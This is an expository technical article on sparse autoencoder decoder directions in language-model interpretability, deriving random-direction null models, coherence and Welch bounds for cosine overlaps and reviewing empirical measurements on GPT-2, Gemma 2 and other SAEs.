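# Null models and random baselines for overlaps between sparse autoencoder decoder directions

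## What is a decoder direction, and why compare overlaps with chance?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few vectors, called decoder directions, from a large fixed set called its dictionary. A dictionary usually has far more directions than the space has dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles and some must overlap. Researchers use these overlaps to find related features and to judge whether two dictionaries contain the same feature. For both purposes, they need to know how much unrelated directions would overlap by chance.

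### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Its values at any point in the model are the model's activations there. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers move information into it from other tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token's vector separately.

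The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. Directions are a better place to look for meaning. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", and the usual hypothesis is that a model records the feature by adding a multiple of one particular vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when features with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$ produce the activation $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. The features can depend on the text in complicated ways, since only the step from feature strengths to activations has to be linear.

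A space of $n$ dimensions can contain at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably benefits from representing many more features than that. The same paper shows how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Its first experiment trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions.

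Superposition causes interference between features. If the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is on at strength 1, a measurement along a neighbour's direction gives 0.31, even though the neighbour is absent. The toy network can remove a single false reading of 0.31 by subtracting a constant from every measurement and setting negative results to zero. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are on at once, the false reading is 0.62, and some of it remains. This seldom happens when features are sparse, so the network can use superposition with few errors.

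### The SAE and the transcoder

Nobody can read the feature directions off a model's weights or off a single activation. An SAE is an attempt to recover them from a large sample of activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as two equations:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

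$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation vector with $n$ entries. The first equation is the encoder, which takes the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with each of $m$ features' encoder vectors, adds a constant for each feature, and applies the function $\sigma$. The outputs of $\sigma$ are never negative, and most are exactly zero. Some SAEs use a ReLU for $\sigma$, which sets negative values to zero; others use TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest values. The result, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, is the sparse code.

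The second equation is the decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$. It is easier to understand as a sum:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The decoder direction of feature $i$ is the vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The feature adds $\mathbf{d}_i$ times its activation to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training reduces the sum of the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and a penalty on codes that are not sparse.

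*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) gives the same sum with every $\mathbf{d}_i$ at length one. This convention is sensible because doubling the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ while halving $f_i$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the length of a decoder vector is not informative by itself. With the length fixed at one, $f_i$ holds all the information about strength and $\mathbf{d}_i$ specifies only a direction.

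Leask and colleagues worked with eight SAEs on the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Their dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 directions. The largest has 128 directions for every dimension and about 4.8 billion pairs of directions.

A transcoder looks almost the same on paper. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

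$$\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

and train it to minimise

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \text{TC}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1 .$$

An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input $\mathbf{x}$, whereas a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. A transcoder's encoder vectors therefore apply to the MLP's input, and its decoder directions describe the MLP's output. Transcoder features seem about as readable as SAE features. When the paper's authors rated 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's.

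With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the MLP's non-linearity makes the influence of an early feature on a later one depend on the input, so a measurement on one sentence may not hold for the next. A transcoder replaces the MLP with a sum of feature contributions, so part of the connection between two features is fixed and can be computed from the weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends the design to a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for each MLP output from that layer onward.

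### Overlap and virtual weight

The standard measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{a} = (1, 2, 2)$ and $\mathbf{b} = (2, 2, 1)$ have dot product $2 + 4 + 2 = 8$ and length 3 each, so their overlap is $8/(3 \times 3) = 8/9$, or about 0.89. If $\mathbf{b}$ is $(2, 1, -2)$ instead, the dot product is $2 + 2 - 4 = 0$, so the vectors are at right angles and their overlap is 0. Identical directions have an overlap of 1 and opposite directions have an overlap of −1. For decoder directions of length one, the overlap is the dot product. If two such features overlap by 0.3, switching on one of them at strength 10 also moves the reconstruction 3 units along the other's direction.

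Comparisons between dictionaries usually use the maximum cosine similarity (MCS), a feature's highest overlap with any direction in the other dictionary. Leask and colleagues used it to sort the features of a larger SAE into those that a smaller SAE lacks and those that it already has in some form. After exploratory analysis of each model, they set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. The large difference between these thresholds suggests that a raw overlap does not have a fixed meaning.

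An overlap between two decoder directions is a fact about geometry. Whether one feature can affect another is a different matter, and the quantity for that is the virtual weight. The idea comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Since layers communicate by adding vectors to a shared stream, one can multiply the output weights of an earlier layer by the input weights of a later one and get the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. For two transcoder features the calculation shrinks to a single dot product,

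$$v_{ij} = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of the earlier feature and $\mathbf{e}_j$ the encoder vector of the later one. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one on a given token equals its activation times this number. The activation changes with the text and the virtual weight does not.

A virtual weight can help show what a feature responds to. The same authors multiplied the encoder vector of one GPT-2 Small feature by the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested, before anyone had looked at example sentences, that the feature responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

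Two features can have the same decoder overlap but very different virtual weights, depending on the later feature's encoder vector. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the earlier feature has decoder direction $(1, 0)$ and the later one has $(0.6, 0.8)$, so their overlap is 0.6. The virtual weight is 0 if the later feature's encoder vector is $(0, 1.25)$, and 1 if it is $(1, 0.5)$. Both encoder vectors have a dot product of 1 with the later feature's own decoder direction. Virtual weights can also exceed 1, because encoder vectors can have any length.

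This matters in practice because a feature's encoder vector doesn't closely match its decoder direction. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine similarity of only 0.57 between the two. The gap was wider for features with a close neighbour in the dictionary, as one would expect, because an encoder vector that copied the decoder direction would also respond whenever the neighbour was present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a more extreme possibility in TopK SAEs, where a decoder direction can be exactly right even though the feature almost never switches on, because some other feature nearly always has the larger value. A cosine between decoder directions cannot reveal this, so one has to intervene on the feature and see what changes.

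Virtual weights are limited too, because they describe only possible effects. The earlier feature has to be active for the connection to have any effect, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that two features that never fire together can still have a large virtual weight between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trace such connections to superposition, in which features share too few dimensions and end up with links that serve no purpose, called interference weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found them in a trained transformer too.

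### Null models and p-values

So a large overlap or virtual weight may reflect structure or may be a by-product of crowding. To tell which, we can estimate what crowding alone would produce with a null model, a specified random process that generates the same kind of measurement without the structure in question. For overlaps, the simplest is the isotropic null, which draws every direction independently and uniformly from all the directions in the space. We then check where the real measurement falls among the random ones.

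One reason to compare a trained dictionary with random vectors is that good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found directions far from its random starting points. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs from random decoder directions and forced each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point throughout training. These SAEs still reconstructed activations well.

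The p-value is the probability that the null model would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose that two directions in a plane overlap by 0.9. A random direction overlaps with a given one at least this much if it lands within 26 degrees of it on either side, which happens about 14% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.14, so even an overlap this high is weak evidence of a real match in a plane. The p-value is not the probability that the match is a coincidence, because that also depends on how common real matches are, which the null model doesn't specify.

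A researcher who treats every p-value below a cut-off of 0.01 as a discovery will accept about one in every hundred unrelated pairs. Each of these is a false positive, meaning a chance result mistaken for structure.

Whether an overlap of 0.3 is surprising depends on the number of dimensions and how the pair was chosen. Suppose a researcher takes a direction in 128 dimensions, searches a dictionary of 4,096 directions for its best match, and finds an overlap of 0.3. Under the isotropic null, the best match would be at least that good about two times in three, so the result needs no explanation beyond chance. Now suppose the researcher picks a single pair of directions in advance, in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, and again finds 0.3. Under the same null, the probability of an overlap at least that large is about $2 \times 10^{-49}$.

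The settings differ in both the search and the dimension, and both matter. Random pairs in 128 dimensions reach an overlap of 0.3 only about once in 3,600 tries, but a search through 4,096 candidates makes more tries than that. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the chance of a random direction landing within a fixed angle of a given one falls exponentially as the dimension increases.

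A probability of $2 \times 10^{-49}$ means that these two directions were almost certainly not independent draws from the whole sphere, but it rules out only that random process. The directions might still be unrelated in meaning. For instance, the model's activations might lie mostly in a small part of the 2,304 dimensions, making every direction in the dictionary point partly the same way.

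## How much do random directions overlap?

Under the isotropic null, the distribution of a chance overlap follows from geometry alone, so one can calculate the overlaps to expect in a random dictionary of any size. The running example is a dictionary of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions. *Feature Geometry*, a blog post, examines SAEs of this shape from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on the Gemma 2 models. It compares them with a random dictionary made by filling a matrix with independent draws from a normal distribution and scaling each direction to length one. This method samples the sphere uniformly because the joint density of independent standard normal draws depends only on a vector's length, not its direction.

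### One pair

Rotating the whole space doesn't change the overlap between two independent random directions, so we can assume that the first points to the north pole of the unit sphere. The overlap $c$ is then the height of the second above the equator, and the probability that $c$ falls in a given range is proportional to the sphere's surface area between those heights.

In $d$ dimensions, the points at height $c$ form a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, whose size is proportional to $(1-c^2)^{(d-2)/2}$. The surface slopes, so a thin band of height $\varepsilon$ has width $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Multiplying the two gives the density

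$$g(c) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-c^2)^{(d-3)/2}, \qquad -1 < c < 1.$$

The fraction in front, written with the gamma function (an extension of the factorial), only makes the total probability equal to 1. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) starts from this density. In a plane the exponent is −1/2, and overlaps are most concentrated near 1 and −1. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every overlap is equally likely. In four or more dimensions the density peaks at zero, and the peak narrows as $d$ grows.

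The mean of $c$ is zero, since $c$ and $-c$ are equally likely. Its variance is $1/d$, because $c$ is one coordinate of a random unit vector, and the squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expected value. The standard deviation is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the example, this is $1/48$, or 0.021, so about two-thirds of random pairs lie within 1.2 degrees of a right angle.

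The normal distribution with the same variance is a convenient approximation. Expanding the logarithm of $1-c^2$ shows where it comes from and where it fails:

$$(1-c^2)^{(d-3)/2} \approx e^{-dc^2/2}\, e^{-dc^4/4}.$$

The first factor is the normal bell curve. The second stays close to 1 while $c$ is well below $d^{-1/4}$, which is 0.14 in the example, and shrinks quickly for larger $c$. The exact tail is therefore thinner than the normal one, which extends past the maximum possible overlap of 1. In 2,304 dimensions, the normal approximation overstates the probability of an overlap above 0.1 by only 5%, but it overstates the probability of one above 0.3 by a factor of about 140. In 128 dimensions, it overstates the probability of an overlap above 0.3 by a quarter. The error is conservative because it makes large overlaps look less surprising than they are.

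### 134 million pairs

The example dictionary has $16{,}384 \times 16{,}383 / 2 = 134{,}209{,}536$ pairs of directions. We need to know how the overlaps depend on one another to predict how many pairs should have an overlap above a given threshold and how much that number should vary between random dictionaries.

The overlap between A and B is independent of the overlap between C and D because the two pairs share no direction. The overlaps of A with B and A with C are also independent, even though both involve A. Cai and Jiang (2011) call this somewhat surprising in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*. Their proof holds A fixed. Wherever A points, its overlaps with B and C each have density $g$, and they are independent because B and C are drawn separately. Since their joint distribution is the same for every position of A, the overlaps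 are also independent when A is random.

Any two overlaps are therefore independent, but three need not be. If A overlaps by 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C must overlap by at least 0.62. The whole set of overlaps in the example cannot be independent, because all 134 million come from about 38 million free coordinates. *Testing for high-dimensional geometry in random graphs* (2014) uses this dependence to tell, from a list of links alone, whether the links join every two points on a sphere that lie closer than some threshold or were chosen by independent coin flips. The paper counts triangles, because two points that are both close to a third tend to be close to each other.

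Pairwise independence is enough, however, to calculate the mean and variance of the number of pairs whose overlap exceeds a threshold. If each of $P$ pairs exceeds it with probability $p$, the expected number is $Pp$, even if the overlaps are dependent. The variance of a sum depends only on the variances and pairwise covariances of its terms, so pairwise independence makes it $Pp(1-p)$, the same as for independent trials. The table applies these formulas to the example.

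| Overlap | Exact probability of exceeding it | Normal approximation | Expected pairs above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2 × 10⁻³ | 8.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 million |
| 0.10 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 101 |
| 0.12 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 1.6 × 10⁻²² | 4.0 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.30 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

A random dictionary of this shape should have about 101 pairs with overlaps above 0.1, give or take 10, and about as many below −0.1. Overlaps of 0.05 are unremarkable, since more than a million pairs exceed that by chance. An overlap of 0.2 should not occur.

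By the same argument, the mean squared overlap has expected value $1/d$, and its standard deviation across random dictionaries of this shape is 0.012% of that value. A dictionary whose mean squared overlap was 1% above $1/d$ would be about 80 standard deviations from the null. With this many pairs, almost any departure from uniformity is statistically detectable, even if it matters little.

### Nearest neighbours and the largest overlap

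The highest of many overlaps follows a different distribution from a single one. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one overlap is at most $x$. The highest of $M$ independent overlaps is at most $x$ only if all of them are, so its distribution function is

$$F_{\max}(x) = F(x)^M.$$

For one direction compared with $M$ random ones, this rule is exact because, once the first direction is fixed, its overlaps with the others are fully independent, not just pairwise. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* applies the rule to SAE dictionaries. The post also notes that when many features are compared with the same dictionary, their highest overlaps could be correlated, although its author expects the effect to be negligible. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives a baseline for the mean highest overlap from the same kind of calculation and reports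 that it agrees with simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03% for dimensions from 128 to 1,024.

In the example, each direction has 16,383 others to compare with. Setting $F(x)^{16{,}383}$ equal to one half requires $1 - F(x) = 4.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Solving for $x$ gives a median nearest-neighbour overlap of 0.082, about four standard deviations above the mean for a random pair. Ninety percent of nearest neighbours should have overlaps between 0.074 and 0.094. An overlap of 0.082 still corresponds to a wide angle of 85 degrees.

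The largest overlap in the whole dictionary is harder to analyze because the 134 million overlaps are not jointly independent. Cai, Fan and Jiang use the Chen–Stein method, which shows when the number of rare events approximately follows a Poisson distribution. The overlaps of any two pairs are independent, even if the pairs share a direction, so large overlaps have little tendency to cluster. If $\lambda$ is the expected number of pairs with overlap above $x$, the probability that there are none is close to $e^{-\lambda}$. This probability is one half when $\lambda = 0.69$, which corresponds to $x = 0.119$. By the error bound in Cai, Fan and Jiang's proof, the true probability at that point is within 0.2 percentage points of one half.

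The largest overlap should be about 0.12, and in nine out of ten random dictionaries it would fall between 0.114 and 0.128. Including strongly negative overlaps gives twice as many chances for a large value, so the median of the largest overlap rises slightly to 0.121. Mathematicians call the largest absolute overlap the coherence of the set.

There is also a rough formula. For $N$ directions, Cai and Jiang show that the coherence approaches

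$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{d}}$$

when $\ln N$ is small compared with $d$. In the example this gives 0.130, which is 7% too high, because the approach is slow. Their more detailed limiting law, in the version that Cai, Fan and Jiang give for the largest positive overlap, yields a median of 0.118, much closer to the 0.119 from the exact density. That law contains a correction that depends on $(\ln N)^2/d$. The correction comes from the factor $e^{-dc^4/4}$ above, which stops being negligible at the largest overlap once $\ln N$ is comparable with $\sqrt{d}$.

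In this formula, dimension matters far more than dictionary size. Doubling the example dictionary to 32,768 directions would raise the typical nearest-neighbour overlap only from 0.082 to 0.085, whereas quartering the dimension would roughly double it. A dictionary in 2,304 dimensions would need more than $10^{160}$ directions for its largest chance overlap to reach 0.7.

The next table shows the same null model in three settings. The 128-dimensional setting has the size used in the earlier example of a search for the best match, and the 768-dimensional setting is the largest GPT-2 Small dictionary that Leask and colleagues studied.

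| Dimensions | Directions | Standard deviation of one overlap | Median nearest neighbour | Median largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4,096 | 0.088 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 768 | 98,304 | 0.036 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.082 | 0.119 |

The best match of 0.3 in the earlier illustration is just below the median nearest-neighbour overlap in the first row. Numbers like these are the starting point for setting a cut-off for all pairs, which also requires considering false positives, and for comparing two separately trained dictionaries, which raises other problems.

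These results don't depend heavily on drawing directions exactly from the sphere. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) derives laws for the coherence of a matrix whose entries are drawn independently from a common distribution, which need not be normal. The coordinates must still be independent and have equal variance, conditions that directions learned from real activations may not meet.

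### The least overlap that any dictionary can have

Carefully arranged directions can overlap less than random ones, but only down to a limit that L. R. Welch published in 1974. He wanted sets of radio signals that would interfere with one another as little as possible. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) gives the following short derivation.

The overlaps among $N$ directions form an $N \times N$ matrix. Each diagonal entry is 1, so the diagonal adds up to $N$. The matrix's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it stretches certain vectors, also add up to $N$. Since the directions lie in $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ of the eigenvalues can be nonzero.

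The squares of all the entries in this matrix add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. When $d$ numbers have a fixed sum $N$, their squares add up to the least when the numbers are equal, in this case $N/d$ each. The squared entries therefore total at least $d \times (N/d)^2 = N^2/d$. Subtracting the $N$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by the $N(N-1)$ remaining entries gives the bound:

$$\text{mean squared overlap} \;\geq\; \frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}.$$

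The earlier toy model has five features in a plane, so $N = 5$, $d = 2$ and the bound is $3/8$. In a regular pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The mean of the squares is exactly $3/8$, so no arrangement of five directions in a plane has a lower mean squared overlap. Five random directions in a plane would average $1/2$.

An arrangement that reaches the bound is called a tight frame. Its directions cover the space evenly, in the sense that the squared overlaps of any unit vector with all $N$ directions add up to $N/d$. Random directions come close to this. Ehler (2011), in *Random Tight Frames*, calculates their expected squared distance from perfect evenness, on a suitable scale, as $(1 - 1/d)/N$, which shrinks as the dictionary grows.

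In the example, the bound is $14{,}080 / (2{,}304 \times 16{,}383)$, or 0.00037, while a random dictionary averages $1/2{,}304$, or 0.00043. So even a perfect arrangement would have a mean squared overlap only 14% lower than that of random directions. For 98,304 directions in 768 dimensions, the difference would be less than 1%. If the directions occupied only part of the space, the dimension of that part would replace $d$, and the bound would be higher.

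Small overlaps are unavoidable in any dictionary with more directions than dimensions, but they do little harm when features are sparse, so that few are active at once. Suppose 64 features with random directions in $d = 2{,}304$ dimensions are active at strength 1. Each adds a random amount with variance $1/d$ to the reading of an inactive feature, so that reading has standard deviation $\sqrt{64/2{,}304}$, or about 0.17, which is easy to tell from a true reading of 1. If 2,304 features were active at once, the standard deviation would be 1, and an inactive feature would be hard to tell from an active one.

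Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this background overlap affects how well whole models perform. In their toy model, when every feature is represented and the directions overlap, the loss falls in proportion to $1/d$, as squared overlaps do, across a wide range of feature frequencies. They find a similar relation in four families of open language models. The matching exponent gives some support to their argument, but other explanations of scaling also predict that loss falls as a power of model size.

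Random directions already have a mean squared overlap near the minimum, so a value near the minimum is poor evidence that training has found an efficient arrangement. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) makes this point with a slightly different measure. It uses the best possible linear reader for each feature, a vector that responds to that feature at strength 1 and as little as possible to the others. In seven random dictionaries, interference measured this way was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum. In the example, a feature's raw squared overlaps with all the other directions add up to about 7.1. The best reader would cut this total to about 6.1, the least that the bound allows on average, so the ratio for raw overlaps is 1.16.

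A dictionary can reach the lower bound on mean squared overlap exactly and still contain features that can't be told apart. For example, an orthonormal basis listed several times covers the space evenly, so it reaches the bound, but every feature has an exact duplicate and no reader could tell which copy was active. An average over all pairs can hide these few overlaps of 1 because the other overlaps are all zero.

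The largest overlap does reveal the duplicates, and by that measure random dictionaries are far above the theoretical lower limit. The largest squared overlap cannot be less than the mean squared overlap, so the coherence of the example dictionary is at least $\sqrt{0.00037}$, or 0.019. A random dictionary's coherence is 0.121, about six times that. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that only an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair of directions has the same absolute overlap, reaches the lower limit. Liu, Liu and Gore point out that such a frame can have at most $d(d+1)/2$ directions. That maximum is three in a plane, so the pentagon, with five directions, cannot reach its lower limit of 0.61, and its largest absolute overlap is 0.81. The example dictionary has few enough directions to meet this condition, but that does not guarantee that a suitable frame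 exists.

Strohmer and Heath's *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* studies arrangements that make the largest overlap as small as possible, whether or not they reach that limit. *On the Search for Tight Frames of Low Coherence* (2020) finds that random directions do significantly worse than the best arrangements when the dimension is fixed and the number of directions grows. If training pushed features apart to reduce interference, the mean squared overlap could drop by at most 14% in the example, but the largest overlaps could fall much further below their chance values.

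## How much do trained decoder directions overlap?

In trained dictionaries, most pairs of decoder directions are close to a right angle, as in a random dictionary, but many more pairs have large overlaps than chance would produce. Training could in principle have the opposite effect and spread directions further apart than chance does. The size of the excess depends partly on how one measures it.

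### Measuring one dictionary

If the rows of a matrix $D$ are the $N$ decoder directions scaled to length one, entry $(i, j)$ of $DD^{\top}$ is the overlap between directions $i$ and $j$. The matrix $DD^{\top}$ is symmetric and its diagonal compares each direction with itself, so only the entries below the diagonal are needed. We can then plot a histogram of these entries on the same axes as one for a random dictionary with the same number of directions and dimensions. A logarithmic vertical axis helps, because on a linear one a few thousand pairs in the tail would be invisible beside the 134 million near zero.

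For 16,384 directions, the matrix of inner products between all pairs takes about 1 GB of memory at four bytes per entry. For 98,304 directions it takes 39 GB, so one computes it in blocks and adds up the counts from each block.

The conclusion can depend on the choice of summary statistic. Suppose half of the running example's 16,384 directions are random and the other half are exact copies of them.

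| Statistic | Random dictionary | Every direction duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap | 0 | 0.00006 |
| Mean absolute overlap | 0.01662 | 0.01668 |
| Mean squared overlap | 0.00043 | 0.00050 |
| Median nearest neighbour | 0.082 | 1 |
| Largest overlap | 0.119 | 1 |

Half the directions in the dictionary duplicate the other half, yet the mean absolute overlap rises by less than half a percent, because only one pair in 16,383 is a duplicate. Each direction's overlap with its nearest neighbour reveals the duplication. The largest overlap in the dictionary does too, but a single duplicated pair would raise it just as much, and a slight excess spread over millions of pairs might not change it.

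The sign of an overlap also matters. SAE feature activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features pointing in opposite directions to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) records each feature's largest overlap by magnitude and reports pairs whose encoder vectors and decoder directions are both nearly opposite. A search for the highest signed overlap would miss these pairs, and their negative overlaps would cancel positive ones in a signed average.

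Anyone measuring overlap also has to decide whether to include dead features, which never activate. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 12,288 directions on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Without their method's stabilising steps, an average of 9,767 directions were dead. Only about 4% of the pairs in such a dictionary join two live features, so a histogram of all pairs would mostly show overlaps that involve a dead feature.

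### An early measurement from 2023

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the 2,048 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. A reader calculated the overlaps among the other features and reported in a comment a mean of about 0.0026 and a variance of about 0.002. Overlaps between random directions in 2,048 dimensions would have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 0.0005.

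The mean overlap is only about an eighth of the standard deviation for a random pair, but with some 21 million pairs it is still more than 500 standard errors from zero. The variance is four times the chance value. Including the rare features would have lowered it to about 0.0007, or 1.5 times chance, if their directions were close to random.

Using the encoder by mistake would have given a very different answer. Nanda found that nearly all the rare features had almost the same encoder vector, while their decoder directions were scattered. About a third of all pairs would have an encoder overlap above 0.8.

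We can't tell from the two summary numbers which pairs caused the excess variance. Every frequent feature could have ten exact copies, or 40 neighbours at an overlap of 0.5. The whole distribution of overlaps could also be wider, since 0.002 is the variance that random directions would have in about 500 dimensions. In the comment's analysis, the excess remained after the features concentrated on a few neurons were removed, which rules them out as the explanation. The SAE also had a bug that let the lengths of its decoder vectors drift during training. Cosine similarity corrects for length, but Nanda warned that the bug might have affected other results.

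### Gemma 2, layer by layer

Thomas Walker's *Feature Geometry* makes a broader comparison, using one Gemma Scope SAE for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Walker reasoned that a well-trained model should spread its features evenly to reduce interference, so departures from an even spread might help to compare layers. He calculated all the pairwise overlaps within each SAE and looked at those beyond ±0.1. A random dictionary of the same size should have only about 200 such pairs, or 1.5 per million.

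The trained dictionaries had heavier tails than the random one. The difference was smallest near the first and last layers and largest in the middle. Walker guesses that middle layers combine simple features into more complex ones, which then overlap, but says this needs more investigation.

He also compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, a larger model with 3,584 dimensions, at layers 9, 20 and 31. He had expected tuning to make the directions less even. It did so slightly at layers 9 and 31, but at layer 20 it made them considerably more even. These comparisons are fair because both versions have the same dimension. Comparing the 2B and 9B models this way would be misleading, because an overlap of 0.1 is 4.8 standard deviations from zero in the smaller model and 6.0 in the larger. A random dictionary of 16,384 directions in the larger model would usually have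 no pairs with overlaps beyond ±0.1.

The cut-off also limits the study to the tails, which leaves out the great majority of pairs. A bigger problem is Walker's assumption that the SAEs work about equally well at every layer. If they don't, the pattern across layers may partly reflect differences in SAE quality.

### Overlap as a measure of quality

Later work gives a reason to worry about this, because it shows that overlap depends on a training setting. The setting is L0, the average number of features active per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, measure the mean absolute overlap,

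$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)|,$$

and use it to judge whether an SAE's L0 is right. They first built artificial activations from 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. Among SAEs trained at different values of L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at 11, where the SAE also recovered the true features.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on two language models. For a layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the curve had a clear minimum, as in the artificial data. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was high at low L0 but almost flat over a wide range above that. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ began to rise sharply as L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks that test how well a few features can predict a labelled property of the text. The authors recommend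 $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out values of L0 that are clearly too low, since a flat curve can't identify the best L0 and the match with the benchmark was looser at high L0.

This use of overlap does not need a random baseline, because it compares SAEs of the same size on the same activations. The isotropic null would give a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of 0.0166 in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, but the comparison depends on the shape of the curve. The result is also relevant to Walker's layers. If the same L0 is about right for the first layer and too low for the middle ones, decoder directions in the middle dictionaries would overlap more even if the model's features were equally well spread. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that public SAEs with an L0 below 100 are very common.

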